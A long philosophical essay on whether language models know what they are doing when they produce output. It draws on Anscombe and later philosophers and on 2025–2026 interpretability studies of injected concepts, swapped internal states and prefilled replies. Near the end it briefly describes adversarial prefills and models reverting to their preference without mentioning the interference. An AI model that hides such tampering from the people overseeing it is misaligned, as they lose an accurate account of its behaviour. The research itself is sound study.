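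*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports training a model to predict how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions. The training raised prediction accuracy on records of command-line tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the model also became better at acting. So learning to predict can accompany better action, at least when the model predicts the results of actions. This does not contradict the earlier result, which concerned predicting other people's texts.

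Better predictions and better actions could still have separate causes. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) measures the two separately at 710 decision points in a simulated household. At each point, it compares the probability a model gives to what happened next with the probability it gives to a false alternative. It then samples 64 responses to estimate which action the model would choose. If training improved the model's predictions but didn't change its choices, the model would have learned more about its surroundings without using what it had learned.

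### Does a model ever treat its own words as a slip?

A language model would come closest to the shopper who puts back the margarine if it corrected itself mid-answer because a word did not fit what it was doing.

Pretrained models tend in the other direction. According to Li and colleagues, a single incoherent token can lead such a model astray, and errors can build up because the model bases later words on earlier ones. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being incoherent, a text of 100 tokens would have a 63% chance of containing at least one incoherent token. Continuing from the bad word is reasonable for a predictor, because the best guess about the rest of a text takes into account any odd word already in it. The model treats "margarine" as a fact about the text, as the detective would.

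The tuned models in that study behaved a little more like the shopper. Their answers to the same prompt diverged in the middle and became more alike again towards the end. This might be a return to a plan, or many answers may just end with the same stock sentence. A better test would insert an unexpected digression and check whether the model came back to the points it had not yet covered.

Models can also write explicit corrections, such as "margarine, sorry, butter". These are not enough to show that the model meant to write "butter", because people correct themselves in writing and a network can learn to imitate them. Reinforcement learning can also encourage corrections that lead to better-rewarded answers. What matters is the standard that the correction answers to:

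- If the user has said that the man bought butter, the correction answers to the facts.
- If the user has asked for a recipe with butter in it, the correction answers to the request.
- If either word would have done and the model was going to write "butter", the correction answers to the model's own aim.

Only the last would clearly be a slip from the model's own intention. An agent that adopts a request as its aim can slip in carrying it out, but then the request alone might explain the correction. To separate the two, researchers could ask for any fat, find an internal state that favours "butter", and make the program select "margarine". If the model then corrected itself to "butter", that would suggest the intention was its own. It would be stronger evidence if changing the state to favour "jam" made the model correct itself to "jam". The experiment would also have to rule out the possibility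 that the model rejected the word because someone else had chosen it.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a model revising its plan before anything had gone wrong. The model had to repair a mail server that was rejecting messages to an unknown recipient. After the prediction training, it reasoned in writing that changing the routing settings alone would fail, because the server checks the recipient against a list of recognised recipients before it applies the routing. It decided to change that list instead.

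The model corrected a judgement about what would work rather than a slip in performance, since it had not yet carried out the faulty plan. Whether the correction was right depended on how mail servers behave. But the aim of getting the messages delivered stayed the same while the means changed, as we would expect if that aim guided the reasoning. We can't conclude from one example that it did, because a good predictor of a skilled engineer's notes might write the same revision.

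### Does the test depend on "direction of fit"?

According to the idea of "direction of fit", beliefs should fit the world, and the world should fit desires or intentions. Newstead reads Anscombe this way but does not defend the idea. Frost thinks direction of fit is hopeless as a theory and that Anscombe never held it. Schwenkler agrees with Frost about Anscombe's two lists.

Frost argues that belief and intention differ in more than direction, contrary to what the metaphor of direction of fit suggests. Every belief ought to be true, but intentions do not always have something that ought to match them. In Anscombe's example, a man sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase that could be mistaken. An intention is also normally an intention *to do* something, while a belief is a belief *that* something is so. Theorists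 can remove this difference by letting intention-like states have any content, even that 2 + 2 = 4, but then they lose the connection with action that they wanted to explain.

Frost adds that it is petulant to demand that the world fit our wishes. Someone who no longer fits into last year's jeans can be disappointed, but the jeans have not failed to do anything they ought to have done. Such a standard applies only to something that can recognise it and act on it. If the shopper buys margarine, the shopper has made the mistake, not the world.

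Direction of fit can be described purely causally, without saying what ought to happen. *Direction of fit*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes a robot that shakes hands. The robot stores an expectation of the handshake, and one setting determines how much it revises that expectation. At a low setting, it grips firmly and imposes its own handshake, which the post compares to desire. At a high setting, it adapts completely and the handshake is limp, which the post compares to belief.

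By that measure, a language model's distribution would look like a belief in pretraining, when it changes to fit the text, and like a desire in generation, when the weights are fixed. But something doesn't become a standard just by staying fixed. The robot at its low setting pushes back when the other person's hand moves differently, whereas nothing in sampling moves a drawn "margarine" back towards "butter". Frost also gives counterexamples to causal theories of this type. A car owner's wish that the car were red now may vanish when they see that it isn't, and someone may keep believing in a friend's innocence despite the evidence.

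Anscombe's test still applies despite this criticism because it doesn't depend on the metaphor. Frost takes her to be comparing a state with an event. A belief can be mistaken, and so can a performance, which is something that would be an intentional action if it succeeded. Once the shopper is shopping, his list sets the standard for what he does. A mere desire sets no such standard, since someone who briefly wishes to do something terrible and doesn't do it has made no mistake.

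This makes the test harder for a language model to pass. A high probability for "butter" might be only an inclination, which can go unfulfilled without any mistake. We need to identify a performance, such as ordering butter for a cake, before we can say that the mistake is in the performance. We can then use the test to decide whether the agent or its picture of the situation went wrong, but not to establish that there was an agent.

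### Object, mode and end in a language model

Aquinas distinguishes three respects in which knowledge can be practical. For a more detailed check, the table applies them to the distributions of a pretrained model and a tuned model.

| Respect | Pretrained model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Object: can the model produce what the distribution is about? | Yes, if it is about the next token in a text the model is writing; no, if it is about what people write | The same |
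| Mode: does the model consider it as something to produce? | The distribution gives no sign of this | Possibly, but its greater certainty about its own text is weak evidence |
| End: is the distribution for producing it? | Training aims at accuracy about existing texts | Training aims at good output, but this aim may be only the developers' |

Whether the distribution is practical in its object depends on what we take its probabilities to be about. If they are about the model's own next word, it can be, because a model that is writing can produce the word "butter". But the model cannot change how people have continued such sentences in the past, just as Aquinas's builder cannot make a star. It also can't change what the man in the story bought if he is a real person.

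The mode is harder to establish. With fixed weights, a forward pass gives the same logits whether the program will use them to draw a word or only to measure how well the network predicts a finished text. The builder, by contrast, thinks differently when he asks how to build a house than when he asks what a house is. The text can still make a difference. If it shows that the model is replying to a user, internal states could represent the next word as part of the model's own reply. Tuned models are more certain about their own writing, which fits this idea, but that writing may just be easier to predict.

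Pretraining rewards a network for matching existing texts, so its distribution is speculative in its end, even if somebody later uses it to write. Developers then tune the model to produce good answers, and the reward shapes the distribution toward that purpose. But Aquinas is asking about the end of the knower's own thinking. A cookery book also has a practical purpose, but that purpose belongs to its author and the cooks who use it. The tuned distribution would be practical in its end only if the aim of giving a good answer were at work in the model's own computation, and the reward that shaped the weights is no longer present when the model writes.

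## Is the computation that produces an output also knowledge of it?

Suppose the aim of giving a good answer is at work in a model's own computation. A user asks for the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris". The computation caused the answer and may also have used the knowledge that Paris is the capital of France. Whether the model knew that it was answering "Paris" is a separate question.

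People can have either kind of knowledge without the other. A quiz contestant who doesn't know the capital of France may guess "Paris". She knows what she is answering, but not that it is right. Another contestant knows the capital and mutters "Paris" to herself, unaware that her microphone is on and that the quizmaster is taking this as her answer. She has used her knowledge of France without knowing that she is answering. A man who says "Paris" in his sleep may have neither kind of knowledge, although something in his brain caused him to say the word.

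Anscombe writes about the knowledge of what one is doing, while much of the debate about what language models know concerns facts such as the capital of France.

### Knowing where the Eiffel Tower is

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge of such facts. Budding uses a 1990 definition by the philosopher Martin Davies, who placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge if it stores a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up when asked. It merely conforms to a rule if its outputs agree with the rule, whatever happens inside it.

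A network can conform to several rules at once, so conformity alone does not determine which rule, if any, it knows. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform both to a rule about pointed ears and to one about slit pupils. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar difficulty for Noam Chomsky's theory that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. If several sets of rules fit everything a speaker says, it is unclear what makes one of them the set she knows.

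Davies's answer is that the rule has to match the causes inside the system. Budding explains his three constraints with an imaginary network that completes sentences about sights in Paris and Berlin:

- The inputs and outputs have meanings, so we can group together all the sentences that depend on where the Eiffel Tower is.
- One mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor, helps to produce the answers for the whole group.
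- The sentences in the group share some property that brings this mechanism into play.

A network that had memorised every sentence separately would give the same answers without a common factor. Researchers could tell the two networks apart by intervening. Changing the common factor would change every answer about the Eiffel Tower, whereas changing one pathway in the memorising network would change only one answer.

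Davies himself denied that neural networks of this kind could meet the last constraint. The word "coffee" produces different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no single property. Budding relaxes the constraint and requires only that similar inputs produce patterns close enough for the network to process them alike. This seems reasonable, since the shared property mattered only because it led similar sentences to the same mechanism.

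Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They found activity in the middle layers that mattered for recalling facts, then changed the weights there to insert a new fact. The model usually gave the new answer to paraphrases too, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding illustrates this with an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. After the edit, the model generates text about passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

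This is evidence of a common factor, though not a perfectly separate one, because some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases or affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where the common factor is. Several layers may contribute to it.

Budding sets aside the question of whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. One reason for doubt, which goes back to the philosopher Gareth Evans, is that a speaker uses her tacit grasp of grammar mostly to form sentences, whereas she can use a belief for many purposes. Another is that she may lack the concepts to state the rule she follows.

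But even if tacit knowledge is knowledge, Budding's argument is about the facts a model uses, not what it is doing. Meng and colleagues edited an association in the weights, which stay the same whatever the model is writing, whereas a model's knowledge that it is answering "Paris" would have to start and stop with the answer.

Davies's constraints could in principle apply to knowledge of an action too. A model that is answering "Paris" rather than "Rome" might write "Paris" when it reaches that point in the sentence, say yes if the user asks whether it has named a French city, and correct the answer if the program draws "Lyon". If one state helped to produce all three behaviors, and changing that state to "Rome" changed them all accordingly, the model would have something like tacit knowledge of what it was answering. The state would have to help produce the word itself, because otherwise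 it might form only when the model read its own answer.

### Knowledge in intention

Lucy Campbell's *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge* explains how knowledge of one's own action could differ from knowledge about Paris and still be knowledge. Philosophers usually think that knowing something involves believing it. Velleman can accept this because he treats intentions as beliefs. Campbell rejects the view that knowledge always involves belief, and takes literally Anscombe's description of practical knowledge as knowledge "in intention". On her reading, practical knowledge involves an intention in the way that other knowledge involves a belief.

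She builds on the philosopher John Hyman, who defines knowledge as an ability. For Hyman, a person knows a fact if and only if that fact can be her reason for doing, believing, wanting or doubting something. If someone knows that pangolins are endangered, that fact can be her reason for giving money to a wildlife charity, or for expecting to find pangolins on a list of threatened species.

The reason has to be the fact itself. In an example that Hyman borrows from Jonathan Dancy, Henry watches John McEnroe beat Jimmy Connors on television. He concludes that McEnroe is this year's Wimbledon champion and that his own brother has therefore won a £100 bet. The television is showing last year's final, but McEnroe happens to be beating Connors again at that moment. Henry's belief about the champion is true and well grounded, but it is not knowledge. According to Hyman, Henry thinks his brother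 has won the bet because he *believes* McEnroe is champion, not because McEnroe *is* champion.

The same ability can rest on different things. A dog and a snake can both swim, although their bodies are very different. Campbell suggests that the ability to use a fact as a reason rests on a belief when the fact is about, say, pangolins, and on an intention when it is about what one is doing intentionally.

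Campbell supports this with an example. Asked why she is checking her wallet, she says that she is going to the bar. If someone then asks why, she gives reasons for going, such as that she owes her friend Alexander a drink, rather than evidence that she is on her way. But suppose she meets her housemate, starts chatting and absent-mindedly walks home with her. When Alexander rings, she tells him that she meant to go to the bar. It would be odd to tell him that she had believed she was going and had been missing some information. Campbell concludes that failed practical knowledge leaves an intention, whereas failed knowledge about pangolins leaves a belief.

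This explains why an agent doesn't need evidence for what she is doing. We use evidence to make our judgements match the facts, but here her performance has to match her judgement.

The account is less clear about when an intention is enough for knowledge. Davidson's carbon copier intends to make ten copies and is making them. It is doubtful that he can use this fact as a reason to promise somebody the tenth copy, since he has no idea whether the writing has gone through. Campbell allows that any general rule for when a belief supports knowledge may have to mention knowledge itself. The same may be true of intention, but then her account cannot settle the hard cases.

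Suppose a language model is recommending butter. For the model to meet the account, some state in it would have to work as an intention, guiding the model's words and setting the standard for them. The same state would also have to help the model use the fact that it is recommending butter as a reason for other things. The model might warn a user who avoids dairy, leave salt out of the recipe because the butter is salted, or answer no when asked whether the dish is vegan.

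A state that only raised the logit of "butter" would cause the word without giving the model a reason for anything. States that prepare a rhyme have slightly more uses, since in one of Anthropic's examples changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it, but Hyman's definition requires a much wider range.

Before the next token is drawn, it is not yet a fact that the model is writing "butter", so the model can't use it as a reason. But if the model has begun a recommendation and its aim will steer the rest, it is already doing something that the next words can depend on.

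### Maps, abacuses and agents

But if a model is only a tool, it has no intentions and isn't doing anything that it could know about. Goddu, Noë and Thompson take this view in *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply to Yildirim and L. A. Paul (not the Paul of the two gardeners), who proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge" because they succeed at many kinds of task. Yildirim and Paul think a model's success suggests that it has learned the structure of a task, and that this structure may reflect things and causes in the real world. They acknowledge that the last step takes a leap of faith.

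Goddu and colleagues answer that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. The knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. Goddu and colleagues think a language model is the same kind of tool, which performs its users' tasks and has no tasks of its own.

The comparison with a map is weaker for an agent than for a program that completes one sentence. A map cannot respond when its owner takes a wrong turn, whereas a shopping agent may remove baking spread from the basket and look for butter. Something can also have knowledge while being useful to someone else. People breed and train guide dogs for a purpose, but the dogs still know the way home, and Anscombe's shopper can carry out his wife's order intentionally. The claim that a model acts at all needs a separate argument, but the fact that it is a tool does not settle the question.

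Goddu and colleagues also distinguish predicting what happens from understanding what makes it happen. Someone who sees green, yellow and red light appear on a wall in turn may correctly predict green next without knowing that the light comes from a traffic light outside. They point out that in psychology, "instrumental knowledge" usually means a grasp of how outcomes depend on one's own actions. They argue that people develop this grasp by acting and watching others act, and that no amount of prediction can produce it.

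This objection matters for practical knowledge because Vashti could not crack an egg in order to make a soufflé if she had no idea that her actions had effects. But language models do more than observe, because reinforcement learning changes them according to the results of their own outputs. This training might give a model only habits. To test this, researchers could tell a shopping agent that the "remove" button now empties the whole basket. If the agent stopped using the button when its task required keeping the flour, without further training, it would be using information about what its action would do.

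L. A. Paul's best reply is that interventions can reduce the leap of faith involved in attributing instrumental knowledge to a model. If changing a model's representation of a task's structure changed how it handled many related tasks, that would be better evidence of such knowledge than success alone. But instrumental knowledge would still be about tasks and the world. A model could know how recipes work without knowing that it was recommending one. Instrumental knowledge in Yildirim and Paul's sense is therefore not Anscombe's practical knowledge, even if models have it.

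### Reciting the rules and breaking them

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, makes a different objection. He allows that chatbots have knowledge, roughly in the sense that books contain it, but denies that this knowledge governs their behaviour. A chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly, including some that many amateurs don't know, and then make an illegal move. He argues that it picked up the rules from texts about chess and its style of play from records of games. Its moves usually fit the rules because the people who wrote the texts knew the rules and followed them.

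The illegal moves are weak evidence by themselves. *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs minds*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that people make mistakes in every kind of reasoning, especially when drunk or sleepy, and that these mistakes do not show they lack the ability. A tired chess player may know that she cannot castle out of check and still try it.

Broersen also has an argument that does not depend on errors. He imagines training a model on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but contain only legal games. The model would recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, with nothing in it to detect the conflict. He argues that such a model would be impossible if its stated knowledge were the basis of its play.

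This proves less than he claims. Training a network to predict tokens does not guarantee a connection between rules and play, but one might still form when the texts are consistent. A child who had learned the wrong rules by heart and the right moves by watching would also contradict herself, but we wouldn't conclude from her case that other players make no use of the rules they can state.

A better test may come from Broersen's own standard, that different knowledge in a knowledge-based system would most likely have led to different behaviour. Researchers could edit what a model has stored about how bishops move, much as Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J, and then have it play chess. Broersen would be right about that model if only its recital of the rules changed, and wrong if it also moved its bishops differently.

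Broersen concedes in a footnote that a model's behaviour can depend on knowledge in the prompt. For example, if a prompt introduces a new rule for knights, a model may play by it. He gives this little weight because a model follows a prompt only as far as training has taught it to. But a shopper follows his wife's list partly because somebody once taught him to read, and the list still guides him.

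Broersen exempts statements of fact from his argument. He treats what a chatbot says about the world as the evidence of what it knows, so for such statements its behaviour must match its knowledge. The answer "Paris" is a statement of fact, so his argument does not show that a model fails to use its knowledge of France when it gives that answer.

Broersen argues that people are not disconnected in the way a chatbot is, even though they often fail to do what they know they should. A person who notices such a contradiction gives a reason or an excuse, and then changes either her behaviour or her opinion. A chatbot apologises because training has taught it to, and often makes the same mistake again. It is fair to demand that an agent respond to its contradictions as a person does. But an apology that comes from training can still lead to a real correction, and we can find out whether it has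 only by looking at what the model does next.

Broersen turns to knowledge of one's own actions only near the end. He thinks a truly intelligent agent should have it, and that a chatbot can neither introspect nor observe what it does. He says its descriptions of its abilities come from its programmers, through fine-tuning. The claim about observation is too strong, because each forward pass takes in what the model has already written. The claim about introspection is harder to judge, because a model could learn to describe itself correctly without introspecting.

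### Standing by an answer

Keshet argues that a model neither endorses nor disowns its outputs. He holds that moral responsibility requires commitment. Someone who promises to help a friend can later recognise that she has kept or broken her promise, and she can stand by it or repudiate it. This requires that her intention mean something to her, not just to people who interpret her. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it.

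Functionalists hold that what a mental state does makes it the kind of state it is. On this view, endorsing an answer could mean being in a state that leads one to defend the answer against objections, rely on it later and withdraw it if the reasons for it fail. If a state in a network did all this, the model would endorse its answers, even though it is made of numbers rather than nerve cells.

Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. This is true, but functionalists also care about the causes inside a system. Budding's two imaginary networks give the same answers, but a functionalist can still tell the one with a common factor apart from the one that has memorised every sentence.

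Keshet can still insist that a model's states must mean something to the model itself. He allows that such meaning might have a physical basis, so he has to explain what brains have that no such model could have. He mentions contact with the world through the senses and action, and a unified point of view. To illustrate the lack of a unified point of view, he describes a model that says people ought to keep their promises, later justifies breaking them, and cannot reconcile the two. That is a serious defect in a moral agent, but knowing that one is recommending butter may require a consistent point of view only while one is recommending it.

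Responsibility also takes more than practical knowledge. A three-year-old hiding her father's keys knows what she is doing, but we would not hold her responsible as we would an adult. Keshet could therefore be right that models are not morally responsible, even if they sometimes know what they are doing. Experiments can test his claim that models disown nothing by inserting words into a model's reply that it would not have written.

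### A person and a part of her brain

Some of these arguments would also count against people if applied to brains. Goddu and colleagues describe a language model as linking empty tokens according to probabilities, and Keshet describes it as turning inputs into outputs by statistical patterns. Much of what happens in a brain would look no more like knowledge if described this way. When someone looks at a cup, her visual system estimates its distance from the difference between the images in her two eyes. She knows where the cup is even though no nerve cell in this system does.

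She knows that the cup is within reach. She doesn't know the size of the difference between the two images, although a part of her brain has measured it. Philosophers call her knowledge personal because it belongs to her as a whole, and the measurement subpersonal because it belongs to one of her parts. So a person can know something that none of her parts knows, and her brain can compute something that she doesn't know, as it does when it specifies muscle contractions.

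Keshet's remark that sampling is not choosing has a similar limit. Chance activity in someone's nerve cells may determine which of two identical cups she picks up. That activity is not a choice, but she can still know that she is picking up a cup to make tea.

A forward pass is more like a process in a brain than like a person. Campbell's distinction between an ability and what it rests on suggests how this computation might be related to knowledge. A bird can fly partly because of how its body is built, but its build is not its ability to fly. Similarly, forward passes might enable a model to use the fact that it is recommending butter as a reason. The knowledge would then be this ability, which the computation supports.

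Attributing knowledge to the whole rather than its parts answers the objection that a mere computation cannot know anything, but it helps defenders of practical knowledge in models only if they can say which whole they mean. We know whose ability it is when the whole is a person, but a language model's ability might belong to the network, to the network together with the sampling program, or to an agent that exists only while a task is running.

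### What would turn a cause into knowledge?

These authors would require different things of a state that helps to cause an output before they called it knowledge. Davies and Budding are concerned with knowledge of facts, so their condition needs adapting to actions. The conditions from Anscombe and Campbell are closest to the question about practical knowledge:

1. The model knows what it is doing without having to find out by observing its output. Anscombe requires this.
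2. The state works as an intention, so that if the output doesn't match it, the mistake is in the output. Campbell requires this, following Anscombe.
3. The model can use the fact that it is producing this output as a reason for other things it does. Campbell requires this, following Hyman.
4. The same state helps to produce a whole range of related outputs, and changing it changes them together. Davies requires this of tacit knowledge, as does Budding.
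5. What the model knows makes a difference to how it behaves, and it can restore agreement when the two conflict. Broersen requires this.
6. The model is an agent that understands what its actions bring about, rather than a tool that predicts what comes next. Goddu and colleagues require this.
7. The model's states mean something to the model itself, and it can endorse or disown what it writes. Keshet requires this for moral responsibility.

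## Do experiments show a model knowing its output through what causes it?

Suppose a model has recommended butter, and the user asks whether it meant to. The model might answer by reading the conversation, which would fail Anscombe's condition that the knowledge not rest on observation. Or it might use the internal state that led it to write "butter". The answer alone doesn't show which it used, because with fixed weights the same text always produces the same states.

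To test whether a model's account of its output draws on its internal state or only on the text, researchers can change the state while keeping the text the same. The account should change only if it draws on the state. Anthropic's exchange of "spider" for "ant" changed an answer, not the model's account of one.

### A word that the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word they thought about while reading it. Lindsey then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own reply, and asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

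A model could get this right in two ways. It could now work out what it would have said about the painting and find that "bread" was unlikely, or it could use the prediction it had computed before "bread" appeared. To find out which it does, Lindsey added a direction for "bread" to the model's states at the sentence about the painting. The direction was the model's state when it was about to reply to "Tell me about bread", minus its average state for 100 other words.

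Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, at various depths in the network and five strengths. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer disowned the word. Adding the matching direction in a range of layers slightly past the middle of the network made Claude Opus 4.1 disown the word significantly less often. Lindsey reports the rates only in graphs. Among the nine released models in the study, the effect was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.

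The matching direction had a larger effect than the direction for a random other word, so the disturbance alone does not explain the result. Adding the "bread" direction only after the word had appeared, at the question about whether the model meant it, had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked whether the models could still copy the sentence, in case the added direction had overwritten it. In a related experiment, models could often copy a sentence exactly and also name a concept that Lindsey had added to their states for that sentence.

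On the efficient-cause reading, this result is suggestive, but the added state did not cause "bread". The program inserted the word regardless of the model's states, so the model's answer that it had meant to say "bread" was false. The answer depended on whether the earlier state fitted the word, not on whether that state had produced it.

Besides accepting a word that its states did not produce, a model can disown a word that a state inside it did produce. In another experiment, Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the added concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing. In one trial, Lindsey added "amphitheaters" at a late layer. The model began to deny detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of the denial, remarked that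 this was odd and changed its answer. It treated the word as foreign even though the added state had caused it.

The experiment gives less support to the formal-cause reading. Depending on the earlier state, the model described the same word as an accident or as what it had meant to say. But the description came after the word, so it could not have made the word an intended answer. When Opus 4.1 accepted a word, it also invented an explanation for why it had come to mind, and for "bread" it then backed away from that explanation. Anscombe's question "Why?" should bring out an order that the action already has, but the model supplied these reasons afterwards. The task was also poorly suited to finding means and ends, since people who say the first word that comes to mind usually have no reason for it either.

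### A plan or only a question?

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran the test without adding an artificial direction. As a model reads a text, the program stores numbers for each token, which later forward passes look up through attention. In Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers replaced the stored numbers for a user's message with those from a different message, but left the words of the conversation unchanged.

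The researchers wrote eight pairs of messages, each pair on a different topic. In one pair, the first message was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the second asked the model to describe haggis and explain why it found haggis interesting. The researchers told the model to answer and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

When the model had chosen a food itself, it correctly reported that its answer had not been prefilled. After the researchers swapped in the numbers it had computed for the request for haggis, it falsely reported a prefill. They could produce this false report in all eight topics by trying different moments for the swap, but in only five when the swap began with the first word of the answer.

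The researchers also tried to make the model overlook a real prefill, such as "Haggis is" at the start of an answer to the open question. In the five topics where the model reliably noticed short prefills, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After they swapped in the numbers from the matching specific request, the probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

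Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the stored numbers hold the model's intent, which the model compares with its answer. But the numbers from the request for haggis also record that the user asked about haggis. After the swap, the model may simply have found that an answer about pizza did not fit a question about haggis, a comparison that anyone who read the question could make. The trials without a swap are harder to explain this way, because the model flagged haggis even though it is a food and so fits the open question. Perhaps the model was going to write about another food, or perhaps "Haggis is" was an unlikely way to begin.

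A similar doubt affects the experiment with "bread", since the added direction might have made the sentence about the painting seem to be about bread. A better test would keep the request the same and change only the answer the model favours. Researchers could find two earlier conversations, one that leads the model to answer the open question with pizza and one that leads it to answer with curry, then swap the stored numbers for the question between them. They would also ask the model what the user had requested. If it still answered that correctly but changed its verdict on the prefill, it would probably be comparing the prefill with a plan.

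Even then, the efficient-cause reading would need evidence that the plan produced the answer, because the swap changed only the verdict. The formal-cause reading fits better here than it does with "bread", because a topic can organise a whole answer, so that the model writes one sentence to introduce the food and another to explain why it is interesting.

Other studies have also found evidence that models represent some of what they have yet to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each open question and found that the tuned model settled on one topic much more often than the pretrained model. They also cite Pal and colleagues (2023), who found information about tokens two or three steps ahead in a single state, and Dong and colleagues (2025), who found information about the whole answer, such as its length, before its first token. On the efficient-cause reading, such states matter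 only if changing them changes the words, as replacing a planned rhyme did in one of Anthropic's examples. On the formal-cause reading, the states would also have to represent the coming words as part of something the model is doing.

### Certainty about its own text

A model might also recognise its own writing without reporting it. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for this in the entropy of the output distribution, which is the average surprise of a token drawn from it:

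H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the three words in the shopping sentence, the entropy is about 0.83. A lower entropy means the model is more certain of the next token. The tuned Llama model had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on text from the web. These texts differ in many ways, so the researchers also gave five tuned models one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was most certain when it processed its own answers. The pretrained Llama model was no more certain on its tuned version's answers than on the other models' answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion.

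Part of the explanation is that the model's states register how surprising the latest token was. The entropy of the next distribution rises or falls roughly in line with (S − H)/H, where S is the token's surprise and H is the surprise the model expected. In the butter example, this gives 0.69 for "margarine" (S = 1.41) and −0.51 for "butter" (S = 0.41), so the model should become less certain of what comes next after "margarine" and more certain after "butter". In chats, the entropy also tended to fall after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers pushed the model's states towards those for high surprise, its entropy rose, so these states help to cause the change.

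On the efficient-cause reading, this is a kind of feedback, because the model's earlier prediction affects how it continues. But the feedback starts only once the model has a token to read, and pretrained models show it too. It doesn't support the formal-cause reading, because a model can become less certain about the next word without treating the last one as a step towards anything.

The model's explicit verdict about prefills did not depend on these states. Keeping only the part of the swap that lay along the surprise and entropy directions left the verdict unchanged, while the remaining part changed it as much as the full swap did. The model therefore has one mechanism that adjusts its certainty to what it reads and another that produces its report of who wrote the text.

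### Is the model only noticing something odd?

Attempts to repeat the injected-thoughts experiment have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, reports no successes in 400 trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false positives across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when a tuned model was playing its usual assistant role.

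In *Introspection or entropy?*, a post about 14 open models, adding a concept shifts a model's preference between "yes" and "no", and the post traces this shift to how confident the model was in its answer beforehand. An added concept might therefore tip a nearly undecided model towards "yes" without the model detecting anything.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) compared injecting a thought with telling the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, which adds nothing directly to the model's states. Two open models that had passed Lindsey's test often reported an injected thought when they had been given the instruction instead. The models still couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart when the researchers added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting only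 that something is unusual.

This does not fully explain the result with "bread", because a direction for an unrelated word also makes the model's state unusual but had less effect. Another of their criticisms does apply. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number in the network exceeds a threshold. The rule could be reliable without the network representing its own states. Similarly, a mechanism that measures how well a word fits an earlier state could make a model write "I meant to say that" without understanding what it is to mean something.

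Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), whose work Asvin G. and Lindsey discuss, found a direction in the internal states of a small Llama model that controls whether it claims to have written a text. Pushing the states one way or the other along this direction makes the model claim or deny authorship. Its claim can therefore change without any change in what it was going to write. Training can also produce reports about internal states. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters learned to report injected concepts, including some that were not used in training.

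Studies of prefills in newer models change the text instead of the model's internal states. Wang (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found questions on which models had consistent preferences, then prefilled their replies with the opposite preference. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized that 9–35% of these replies were not its own, with no false positives. Models also often returned to their usual preference without mentioning the interference.

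A model that goes back to its usual preference resembles the shopper who puts the margarine back. On the efficient-cause reading, this suggests that whatever normally produces the model's answers still influences them after the foreign text. But the model might be working out its preference again from the question. Wang found that in longer tasks, whether a model disowned a prefill sometimes depended strongly on hidden formatting details, which a model can notice just by reading.

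*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports that some models cited their ethical guidelines to reject harmful text placed in their replies when asked whether they had intended it. Such an answer at least describes the text as something one should not do, the kind of description that matters on the formal-cause reading. But a model can give this answer by comparing the text with the guidelines. Keshet claims that models disown nothing, and these rejections count against that claim only if we judge disowning by what a model writes.

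### Predicting oneself

In 2024, Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own answers better than a second, stronger model predicted them. They took this as evidence that the model has special access to itself.

Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that models are better at predicting any model that resembles them. A model resembles itself most, so this alone would give it an advantage in predicting itself. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond that.

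This is a good objection to the idea that models have private information about themselves, but it matters less for practical knowledge. If identical twins would order the same soup, each can predict the other's order by deciding what she would have herself, and each still knows her own order by deciding. A neighbour can also know that a woman is opening a window, but the woman's knowledge is practical because of how she knows it. Researchers cannot find out how a model knows its output just by comparing how well two models predict it.

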